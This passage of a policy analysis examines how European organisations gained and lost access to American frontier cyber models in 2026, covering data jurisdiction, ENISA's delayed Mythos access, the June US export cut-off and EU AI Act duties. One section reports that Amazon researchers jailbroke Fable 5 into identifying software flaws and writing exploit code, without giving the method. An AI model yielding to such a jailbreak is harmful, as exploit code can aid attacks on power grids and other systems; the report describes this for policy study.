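The grid company could ask for a server in Europe. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Fable through their clouds and have data centres in the EU. If the company uses Amazon's Bedrock service or Google's equivalent, the cloud provider keeps the retained records instead of Anthropic, and with a European data centre the code does not have to cross the Atlantic. But the 30-day rule applies on every platform, and the choice of cloud can affect admission. Bedrock does not yet support the human review that Anthropic normally requires of vetted users, so for now those users need an exemption from retention to use it.

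Where data is stored also does not determine which governments can demand it. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* advises buyers to ask about jurisdiction separately from retention. The most important law here is the American CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires providers of communication and computing services to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. Congress passed it to settle a dispute in which Microsoft refused to hand over emails stored in Dublin, arguing that an American warrant did not reach Ireland. The Act applies to providers under US jurisdiction, which can include a European company that does enough business in the United States.

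Under the Act, American officials need a legal order in a particular case to obtain data from European servers. If they want the content of files, this is normally a judge's warrant, and the provider can contest the order. The United Kingdom has an agreement with the United States, in force since October 2022, that gives providers a specific ground for objecting when an order would break British law. The EU opened talks on an agreement of its own in 2019. Its Data Act requires cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data, such as source code, where this would conflict with European law. An American provider could therefore face conflicting American and European legal demands. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee under oath that French data would never go to American authorities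 without France's consent. He said he could not, but added that such a transfer had never happened.

Encryption helps more than location does. If only the grid company has the keys, a provider that receives an order can hand over only scrambled files. The US Justice Department has said that the Act creates no new power to make providers decrypt data. The code and the flaws are vulnerable during the scan, when they are readable in the machine's memory. Some chips can seal off that memory even from the data centre's operator, but the company must then trust the chip's maker, usually another American firm. Zero retention also helps, because no order can retrieve a record that no longer exists.

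None of these measures keeps the model running if the United States restricts its export. The CLOUD Act concerns data, while the cut-off of June 2026 was an export control, an order about who may use a technology. Such an order binds an American developer wherever its servers are. Using a European operator changes this only in part. In September 2025, SAP and OpenAI announced a service for the German public sector that would run on Microsoft technology in the data centres of SAP's subsidiary Delos Cloud. German staff would operate the servers, but OpenAI would still supply the models and Microsoft the underlying software.

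### When the weights leave the developer

A developer can also install a model on the customer's machines. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to do this for the US government on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Google sells a version of its Gemini models that runs on a customer's premises without an internet connection. Anthropic does not list such an option for Mythos, nor does OpenAI for its cyber models.

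With an installation of this kind, the grid company could scan its code on a machine with no outside connection. No foreign company would receive the code or the flaws, so an American court could not obtain them from the provider. However, the developer could no longer see misuse, and its weights would be easier to steal. It might therefore encrypt the weights so that they can be read only inside protected chips and only with a licence key that expires. This would make theft harder, but it would also let the developer end access by refusing to renew the key. Even without such a key, the grid company would depend on the developer for newer versions, which an export order could block.

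Open-weight models need no admission at all, and any user, attackers included, can remove the safeguards.

For a regional grid company in the EU, the forms of access compare roughly as follows. Speed means how soon the company could start using a new model after the developer finishes it.

| Form of access | Misuse risk | Speed | Confidentiality | Resistance to a cut-off | European say over terms |
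|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release | Lowest | No use, though some repairs arrive early | Full, since no code leaves | None to lose | None |
| Closed partner group (Glasswing) | Low | Early for members, late for everyone else | Weak: code and flaws go abroad | Weak | Very little; the US government is consulted |
| Vetted users (Daybreak, Cyber Verification Program) | Moderate | Days to weeks after applying, longer for the top tier | Weak by default, better with customer-held records and keys | Weak | Little, though the criteria are public |
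| Public version with safeguards (Fable) | Low per user, but with many users | Immediate, with some security work blocked | Weak by default, better with customer-held records and keys | Weak | Little over who may use it; the AI Act covers safety |
| American model in a European data centre | Same as for the version hosted | Same, or somewhat later | Better, but the CLOUD Act still reaches American providers | Weak | Some, through the hosting contract and EU data law |
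| Weights at the customer's site | Moderate; theft is irreversible | Slow: needs a special agreement and hardware | Strong | Strong for the installed version, unless its licence key expires | Good over daily use, little over updates |
| Open weights | Highest | Immediate, but usually months behind the best closed models | Strong on the company's own machines | Strongest | Full over use, none over what developers publish next |

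## Why did EU agencies wait months for Anthropic's Mythos?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but the European Commission did not confirm until 10 September that ENISA had access to a Mythos model, the newer Mythos 5. Two kinds of access were at issue. Operational access is permission to use a model for real work, such as finding flaws in one's own systems, and a cyber agency wants it to protect government networks. The agency also wants evaluation access, which is permission to test a model's abilities and risks, so that it knows what to warn everyone else about.

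| Date in 2026 | Step | Model | Kind of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces access for about 50 organisations, mostly American | Mythos Preview | Operational |
| 13 April | UK AISI publishes its tests | Mythos Preview | Evaluation |
| 11 May | OpenAI makes an offer to the AI Office and other European bodies | GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber | Evaluation for the AI Office, operational for vetted defenders |
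| 30–31 May | Anthropic offers ENISA a place in Project Glasswing | Mythos Preview | Operational, for defence only |
| 2 June | Anthropic announces about 150 more organisations, some of them European | Mythos Preview | Operational |
| 12 June | The US government cuts off foreign access | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | All kinds |
| 10 September | The Commission confirms ENISA's access | Mythos 5 | Testing; wider use unclear |

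### Britain tests while the EU asks

Soon after the April announcement, POLITICO spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about Mythos, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The BSI learned something about how the model works from these talks but could not test it. ENISA declined to say whether it was in contact with Anthropic. The AI Office was in regular contact with Anthropic under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which the company had signed, but did not say whether they had discussed Mythos.

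UK AISI had already tested the model. It published its results six days after the announcement, and two days later the British government wrote an open letter to business leaders about the increased risk, as Farrell recounts. EU governments could read the British results, but they could not run their own tests or ask the model about the systems that worried them.

On 11 May OpenAI offered the AI Office access to GPT-5.5, its strongest general model, and GPT-5.5-Cyber (Newman and Figueiredo, *OpenAI plans to give EU access to latest ChatGPT model*, 2026). GPT-5.5-Cyber was a version for security work that OpenAI had released in a limited preview four days earlier (OpenAI, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026). The offer also covered European governments, cyber authorities and businesses. The Commission welcomed the chance to follow the model's deployment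 closely and said its talks with Anthropic had not reached the same stage (Quartz, 2026).

TechRepublic's *Locked Out of Claude Mythos, EU Turns to ChatGPT 5.5* concluded from UK AISI's tests that European institutions could now protect themselves as well with GPT-5.5 as with Mythos. That was roughly fair for the first version of Mythos Preview but less so for the newer one, which scored higher than GPT-5.5. The tests also measured only the models' ability to attack systems.

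### An offer that took three months to carry out

Commission officials travelled to San Francisco in the last week of May to ask for Mythos. Over the following weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to unnamed people quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). ENISA told the Financial Times that it was still negotiating the conditions, although some coverage, including Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*, treated the matter as settled. heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reported that one open question was how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model.

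The United States then issued an order on 12 June, which *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes. The Next Web (2026) listed ENISA among the organisations that lost access, although the same article reported that ENISA was in talks only days earlier. The fullest later account, Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* in Business Standard (2026), suggests that ENISA had been offered access but did not yet have a working account. It describes months of wrangling over the type and scope of access, and says the order made agreement harder. Washington later eased its restrictions, but foreign institutions still did not know whether they could get access to Mythos.

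In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed the access and said ENISA was testing Mythos 5. He did not say whether it could also search live European systems for flaws. He added that ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). OpenAI had released Astra that same month. ENISA therefore did not spend the summer without any strong model, and the long wait was only for Anthropic's.

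The wait still hurt defenders. UK AISI had found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, and five months passed between the April announcement and the September confirmation. By that measure, defenders had lost much of their lead time on Mythos Preview by the time ENISA received its first Mythos model.

### What banks and companies obtained

An account for ENISA does not let a bank or a grid company search its own code for flaws, so European finance ministers asked for banks and companies to get direct access. According to The Next Web, the European Central Bank called euro-area banks together after learning that Mythos had found flaws in financial software widely used in the eurozone. The banks that ran the software had to learn about the flaws from others.

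Three of Japan's largest banks reportedly received access to Mythos after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister, Semafor noted in May. The timing suggests that diplomacy helped, but does not prove it. European banks were meanwhile discussing a cybersecurity model with Mistral.

Some European companies did obtain American models that spring. Deutsche Telekom, the Spanish companies BBVA and Telefónica, the German broker Scalable Capital and the British security company Sophos were among those with access to GPT-5.5, according to TechRepublic. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic's June expansion then offered Mythos Preview to organisations in countries including France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium and Sweden. Anthropic declined to name the new organisations,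 according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders cannot tell how many were European or how many had started work before the cut-off ten days later.

Other organisations had to lobby for access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported on 9 June that organisations had spent two months pressing Anthropic. Anthropic was preparing a formal programme for Mythos 5 but gave no date. From August, enterprise customers could at least get the model's findings through Claude Security.

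### Why the EU waited

Anthropic said it limited access for safety reasons. In June it said that general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. This explains why the first group was small, but it explains less well why so many of the members were American. Part of the answer is that Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation maintain software that much of the world runs. Safety hardly explains why the BSI could not test the model. JPMorganChase was in the group from the first day, even though a large bank, like a national cyber agency, is an attractive target for thieves.

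Limited computing capacity is a weaker explanation. In late April the White House rejected Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to about 120, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Officials believed Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reply that "Compute is not a constraint". The company had an interest in saying so, but about a month later it announced access for 150 more organisations. One agency running tests would also have needed far less capacity than 70 companies searching all their code.

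The evidence for American influence is much stronger. Anthropic maintained that it needed clearance from Washington before giving the model to foreign governments, according to Quartz, citing CNBC. *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model*, a Bloomberg report published in the Miami Herald on 28 May, quotes an unnamed person as saying that EU access would likely require US approval. By then the US National Security Agency was already using Mythos. The administration apparently had no special objection to the EU, since one person familiar with the talks said it worried about sharing the model with non-American governments in general. That account comes from MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that relayed CNBC's reporting and is a weak source on its own.

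These accounts come from unnamed sources, and none identifies a legal order that required clearance before June. Anthropic may have been obeying a firm instruction or avoiding another dispute with a government it was already fighting in court over military use of its models. The EU would have waited either way, but Anthropic would have had more choice in the second case. The June order is public and clearly interrupted the talks.

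The Decoder blames the wait on Europe's lack of a counterpart able to work with developers at their own technical level. UK AISI had £100 million in public funding and more than 100 technical staff, and had tested at least 16 models, three of them before their public launch. The AI Office had more than 125 staff, but only some of them worked on safety, and it had struggled to hire. According to Farrell, Britain got round its own pay rules by counting experts' salaries as research spending, and could offer double the normal civil service rate. The AI Office offered its technology specialists contracts that came up for renewal every year and ended after six years.

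This difference probably explains why Britain was first in April, since Anthropic already knew the institute and could use its results. It does not explain the rest of the delay. Banks do not need a state testing laboratory to search their own software, and OpenAI offered its models to the AI Office despite the office's staffing problems.

Europe also had no single body to negotiate for everyone. The BSI and the Commission negotiated separately, ENISA was to receive the model, and the AI Office supervised the developer. Daniel Privitera, founder of the Berlin non-profit KIRA, told POLITICO that Europe had no plan for securing access. Negotiating with several bodies leaves more questions to settle, but no one involved has publicly blamed the delay on this, and OpenAI addressed several of the bodies in one offer.

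Anthropic might also have been wary of giving a model to a regulator. UK AISI cannot fine it, whereas the Commission would gain that power in August. Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped draft the AI Act, told POLITICO that the EU was on the sidelines because Anthropic had not released the model on the European market, where binding duties would apply. Anthropic then made its offer to ENISA, which does not supervise developers. This evidence of wariness is circumstantial, and some evidence points against it. Anthropic had given the Commission what its spokesman called "extensive information" about the model's risks, and OpenAI offered its models to the Commission despite facing the same law.

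The main cause of the delay probably changed over time. Britain's testing capacity and existing ties gave it a head start in April, and by May Washington's resistance was the main obstacle. After the offer, the June order and the disagreement over terms kept ENISA waiting. Some of that last delay may have been Europe's own choice. Limiting how much a foreign company can see of an agency's systems protects the agency's independence, and ENISA may have accepted a later start in return for better terms.

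### Did repairs made abroad protect Europe anyway?

European organisations benefited from Mythos long before ENISA had it. Anthropic says the model found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The maintainers of the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, fixed several flaws that together could have let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. The maintainers of FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, fixed a 16-year-old flaw. By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. When Amazon, Microsoft and Google fix flaws in their own data centres, their many European cloud customers benefit without having to do anything.

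So Europe was not left defenceless. Where Europeans and Americans use the same software, it may even have been best to give the model first to the people who could fix that software, wherever they were. A German agency that found a flaw in Windows would still have had to report it to Microsoft.

Customers must install most other repairs themselves, and many are slow. In an ENISA survey of companies that manage IT systems for other organisations, 45% took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026). Attackers can turn a newly published flaw into a working attack within days, sometimes within minutes. If one of these slow companies looks after the grid company's firewall, a patch released in America in April could reach the firewall in July, after attackers have had three months to study it. Earlier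 access to Mythos would not have helped such a company much either.

Repairs made abroad don't fix flaws in code that nobody abroad has examined. The grid company's control software may come from a European manufacturer with a few dozen customers. Its engineers may have written the programs that connect this software to the billing system, and only they have the code. They can also make mistakes in setting up their network, even when every product in it is sound. UK AISI found a mistake in its own cloud set-up that no supplier's patch would have corrected. Anthropic's June expansion covered power and water, so some European manufacturers may have been able to examine their products, but companies could not examine their in-house systems until they had a capable model themselves.

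European agencies also needed to judge the danger for themselves. heise's *Anthropic* reported in April that, without access, they were learning about Mythos from the press and American colleagues. Even with patches from abroad, an agency without access cannot check whether a developer is exaggerating or test the model on the industrial systems that matter most in its own country.

### Access since September

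The Mythos model ENISA gained access to was already one version behind. Anthropic had finished Mythos 5.1, which the Commission said ENISA would not receive. One person quoted by Bloomberg said UK AISI did not have it either, so Britain's technical strength no longer guaranteed access to the newest model.

On 6 October Anthropic opened Mythos 5.1 to organisations that qualify for its verification programme and promised to include later models. It is unclear whether ENISA, whose access was negotiated separately, moved into the programme with the members of Project Glasswing. European banks and grid companies can at least apply under published rules, which they could not do for Mythos in April.

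The newest released model may still be well behind what a developer has in-house. On 1 December EU digital ministers discussed a finding Anthropic had made with unreleased Claude models. Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic* reports that the models had solved some of the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. Such standards protect private messages and let a computer check that a software update is genuine. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the finding showed that Europe must be very strong in cybersecurity. Agencies with access only to released models learn of such results when the developer chooses to announce them.

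## What happened when Washington cut off foreign access in June 2026?

The order that interrupted ENISA's negotiations reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, required the company to obtain a government licence before letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had released the two models three days earlier, Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of Project Glasswing partners. It responded to the order by switching off both models for everyone, including Americans.

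| Date in 2026 | Event | Position of European users |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on voluntary government review of new models | No change |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Fable 5 open to all, Mythos 5 to chosen partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence for all foreign access | Neither model available |
| 26 June | The department exempts listed organisations for Mythos 5; OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to a small group | Fable 5 still off; Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 only through approved organisations |
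| 30 June | The department lifts the licence requirement | Permission restored, Fable 5 still off |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 | Fable 5 available; foreign Mythos partners still waiting |

The export controls lasted 18 days, and Fable 5 came back on the nineteenth day. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* gave the length of the cut-off as 18 days. Bove's (2026) *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* gave two weeks, which is right only for the American organisations that Washington allowed to resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June. Some foreign institutions, including ENISA, waited much longer.

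### What the order required

Lutnick addressed the order to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes from a copy of the letter seen by Bloomberg News. Lutnick demanded a licence for any transfer of the models abroad or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Under American export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. The order therefore covered a French engineer working on a visa in Anthropic's office as well as one at a power company in Lyon.

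The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as requests arrived. An ordinary account includes an email address and a payment card, but no proof of nationality. The company kept its other models running, including Opus 4.8, the strongest still available to the public.

### The security case

Lutnick did not explain in the letter what had alarmed him. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. The warning came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also sells access to its models. Amazon's researchers had worded requests in a way that made Fable 5 point out several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

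Officials had good reason to take the report seriously. A method that removed Fable's safeguards entirely would have given any customer the abilities of Mythos, which Anthropic considered fit only for vetted partners. Officials could not yet know how far the method could bypass the safeguards. They could reverse a suspension later, but not a break-in at a power company. John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, later compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

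Administration officials also said Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A call with Amodei deepened their distrust of how the company handled risk, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Exame's *No encontro do G7, Claude e ChatGPT entram na mesa dos líderes* (2026).

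Anthropic ran its own tests in response, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. It also reports that every model tested could write the same exploit, even Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. If these results are correct, Amazon's method gave attackers no new capability. Anthropic ran the tests while trying to get its product back into service, and its first statement had not mentioned the exploit. But anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls after the department's own testers had examined the safeguards.

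The order was also poorly matched to the danger. An American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one, and a foreign spy could lie about nationality when opening an account. In practice the order stopped American misuse too, but only because Anthropic could not tell American customers from foreign ones. Washington did not distinguish allies from adversaries either. The British government, whose AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

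Trump called Anthropic "radical left" and "woke" on social media, which made the security motive harder to believe. The risk still justified a pause of a few days while experts studied the report, but a worldwide ban by nationality that lasted 18 days is much harder to justify.

### A new use of export law

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, published on Mondaq, examines the two legal provisions Lutnick relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia. The department does this through an "is informed" letter, which can bind a single company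 without a published rule.

According to the lawyers, the department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. A January 2025 rule had covered only model weights, and the Trump administration had decided not to enforce it. The department also treated remote use as an export, although it had concluded in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that foreigners may use software over the internet without a licence if no technology or source code is transferred. A grid company with hosted access also uses the model remotely, without ever receiving it.

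The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would give the department power over remote use. The lawyers read the bill as a sign that the department lacks this power today. They accept that the worry about foreign military intelligence has a factual basis, but know of no precedent for using that worry to restrict every foreigner in every country.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives also questioned the order in a letter to Lutnick on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether he had consulted and given public notice as the 2018 Act requires, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and whether anyone had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The department has since lifted it,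 so the court may never decide whether it was lawful.

### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. A source told Reuters that more than 100 companies and institutions had access, according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies*. Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards than Mythos 5, stayed unavailable to all users for another four days because Washington was willing to trust particular customers before it trusted the safeguards.

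To get the remaining controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of attempts. The filter also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming and debugging, so when a grid engineer regained access to Fable 5, it was somewhat less useful than before.

Anthropic also made lasting promises to the US government. It would give selected agencies earlier access to models that advance abilities important to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would also tell officials about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share its reports on attackers before publishing them, and set aside computing power for government research. The published commitments include no similar promises to European governments, although European users had lost access too.

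### OpenAI's limit on GPT-5.6

OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI said it had limited the release at the government's request and had told officials who the partners were. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

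The request grew out of the executive order of 2 June, which invites developers to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. The process is voluntary, but OpenAI had just seen its main competitor lose two products overnight. A European grid company outside the chosen group was as fully excluded as it would have been under an export order. It also had less to contest, because OpenAI had agreed to the limit and there was no licence requirement to challenge in court.

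OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step and expected a wider release within weeks. The limit proved temporary, since OpenAI later offered GPT-5.6 models through Daybreak.

### What Europe lost and how governments replied

Most users lost little at first. The public had used Fable 5 for only three days, hardly long enough for a hospital or grid company to come to depend on it, and a company could go back to Opus 4.8 the same evening. Fable's safeguards also already blocked much security work. Organisations that had Mythos 5 lost more, because no public model was as helpful in finding security flaws.

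The order alarmed European governments mainly because it showed that future access was not guaranteed. Zach Meyers, research director of the Brussels think tank CERRE, said a country cut off from advanced models could be "in an extremely vulnerable position" (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*).

The European Commission replied on Sunday 14 June. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier accepted that the new models raised serious security concerns, but he called these a shared challenge and said emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). The next day Henna Virkkunen called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and urged quick adoption of measures to reduce dependence on foreign technology (Xinhua, *EU official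 says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut*, 2026). She later raised the ban with the Trump administration (PYMNTS, *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban*, 2026).

G7 leaders were already due to meet in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, and Amodei and Altman joined them for lunch on the last day. French President Emmanuel Macron welcomed Washington's recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction, according to AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz hoped for close coordination with Washington and said the technology should be available to all countries, as quoted in The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026).

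The leaders discussed a scheme to let "trusted partners", either countries or companies, use advanced American models for defence. Macron expected progress within weeks, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. In their joint statement, the leaders asked officials and experts to study how frontier AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs.

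European pressure probably did little to end the cut-off. The first easing of the restrictions, nine days after the summit, benefited American organisations, and Lutnick attributed it to his department's work with Anthropic. The summit may have helped in another way, since Trump met Amodei there and later said he no longer considered Anthropic a national security threat.

In Europe, both centrist and far-right politicians responded to the order by calling for AI sovereignty. They included Gabriel Attal, the centrist French presidential candidate, as well as Jordan Bardella of the French far right and Geert Wilders of the Dutch far right, according to Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*. Researchers disagreed about how Europe should respond. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Konrad Rieck of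 TU Berlin says Europe must develop and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that Europe could match Mythos and would rather secure access through contracts, linked to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats.

### Weaponised interdependence

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described this kind of power. They argued that global networks concentrate traffic in a few hubs instead of spreading power evenly. A state can exploit a hub if it has legal authority over the hub and agencies able to use that authority. It can watch the traffic, which they called the panopticon effect after a prison design that lets one guard see every cell. It can also shut others out, which they called the chokepoint effect.

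One of their main examples was SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money. In 2012, American pressure helped push Iranian banks off the network.

The June 2026 cutoff fits the chokepoint effect well. European users all reached the models through services that an American company controlled, and one letter to that company was enough to end their access. The panopticon effect is also possible, because American officials can seek Anthropic's stored records under the CLOUD Act and the company has now promised to report malicious activity. Both could give Washington information about foreign users, but the accounts of the June dispute contain no evidence that officials used the models to spy on European companies.

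The theory explains less well why users depend on the hub. A bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it, so even an excellent rival network would be of little use until those banks joined it. A grid company needs Mythos because Mythos finds flaws that other models miss, and the company could switch to an equally good model without waiting for anyone else. In principle, this makes an AI developer's position easier to challenge than SWIFT's. Open-weight models lag by only months, but even that is a long time for a company with an unrepaired flaw.

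The speed of a cut-off depends on the technology. Washington has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but chips already installed keep working, and buyers have had time to stockpile, smuggle or find substitutes. A cloud provider can close an account immediately, and the damage may be worse than losing a model because the customer's files and programs are on the provider's machines. A careful customer can keep copies and prepare servers elsewhere. When a hosted model is cut off, the grid company keeps any answers it has saved but immediately loses the use of the model to examine new code. It can switch to an older model within hours, so it loses only the difference in capability between the two. It would lose much more if Washington restricted every recent American model at the same time.

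In June Washington also could not shut out foreigners without shutting out American customers, who then had their own reasons to want the order lifted. The list of approved organisations on 26 June solved part of this problem. The verification programmes that developers have since expanded may solve more of it, because they record who uses the strongest models. A future order against Mythos could probably spare American companies from the start, and Washington would then face less pressure at home to end it.

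Using a chokepoint also gives those cut off a reason to look for another supplier. At the G7, Macron said nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be switched off at any moment. But few buyers had a good alternative in 2026. Europe has its own chokepoint in the Dutch machines that print advanced chips, but using it would have similar drawbacks.

### Could Washington do it again?

When the Commerce Department lifted the controls, it gave up none of the powers it had claimed. Lutnick wrote that it could reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. The provisions he used apply to other developers too, and he could send another letter without waiting for Congress. A court might rule against a second order, but the lawsuit would probably take longer than the 18 days the first order lasted. If Congress passes the Remote Access Security Act, the department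 will have a firmer legal basis for such orders.

Review before release makes a sudden recall less likely, because officials can raise objections before customers depend on a model. It may also delay European users' access. A contract gives them little protection, since the developer must obey an American order whatever it has promised customers abroad.

The Mayer Brown lawyers suggest the department could instead publish a general control, with technical criteria for the models it considers a concern. European companies would find this easier to plan for than a letter sent on a Friday evening. But it would cover every American model that met the criteria, including any that a grid company kept as a backup.

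## What can European law require of a foreign developer?

The Commerce Department could cut off European users because Anthropic, as an American company, must obey American orders. The EU has power over Anthropic because the company sells its models in Europe. The AI Act lets the Commission attach conditions to those sales or stop them, but it does not let the Commission order a developer to supply a European customer.

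### Which models the strictest rules cover

The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Its strictest rules for such models cover those with "systemic risk", meaning models that are at least as capable as the most advanced ones and could cause large-scale harm. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a model is this capable once its developer has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps, to train it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that number or learning that it will. It can argue that the model still poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can classify a model trained with fewer operations as having systemic risk if its abilities are equivalent.

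*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act with the July 2026 changes, includes further conditions for foreign developers. Before selling in the EU, a developer must appoint a representative there, who keeps the technical documents for ten years and answers to the AI Office. A representative who has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act must resign and tell the AI Office why. Developers of open-weight models can avoid some of the paperwork unless the model carries systemic risk.

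### What a developer must do

*Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) adds four duties: testing the model, including by deliberately attacking it; assessing and reducing systemic risks in the EU; reporting serious incidents to the AI Office; and protecting the model and its hardware from intruders.

The duty to reduce risk is probably the most important one for a model that finds software flaws. The developer has to consider how the model might help someone break into a European power grid, and act to reduce that risk. It could train the model to refuse more requests, check customers more carefully or release the model to fewer people. It does not have to help the grid company defend itself. A cautious developer might decide that the simplest way to comply is to sell less in Europe.

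The Act states these duties in general terms, and a Code of Practice for general-purpose models turns them into specific steps. Signing the Code is voluntary. A developer that signs can use it to show that it complies, while one that refuses, as Meta did in 2025, must convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

The European Commission's Action Plan notes that the Code requires signatories to have qualified outsiders test their models and to send any resulting reports to the AI Office. The AI Office can compare these reports with the developer's own account, but an outside evaluator cannot block a release. The Commission plans to set criteria for evaluators and to support a European testing capacity from 2027.

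The Code also lists "staging the access to the model" as an example of a safety measure. The Commission's Action Plan objects to how developers choose their first users, but Anthropic can answer that starting with a small group is the kind of caution the Code recommends. The Blueprint, the guidance on access that the Commission promised for the end of 2026, would suggest criteria for choosing users but add no obligations.

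### From a request for documents to a fine

The Commission has four main powers to enforce these duties.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | It must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline |
| 92 | Test the model, or appoint independent experts to do so | The information is too thin to judge compliance, or there is a systemic risk to investigate |
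| 93 | Request that the developer comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure is necessary and appropriate; a request to reduce a risk needs an evaluation that raised serious concern |
| 101 | Fine the developer | The developer has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings |

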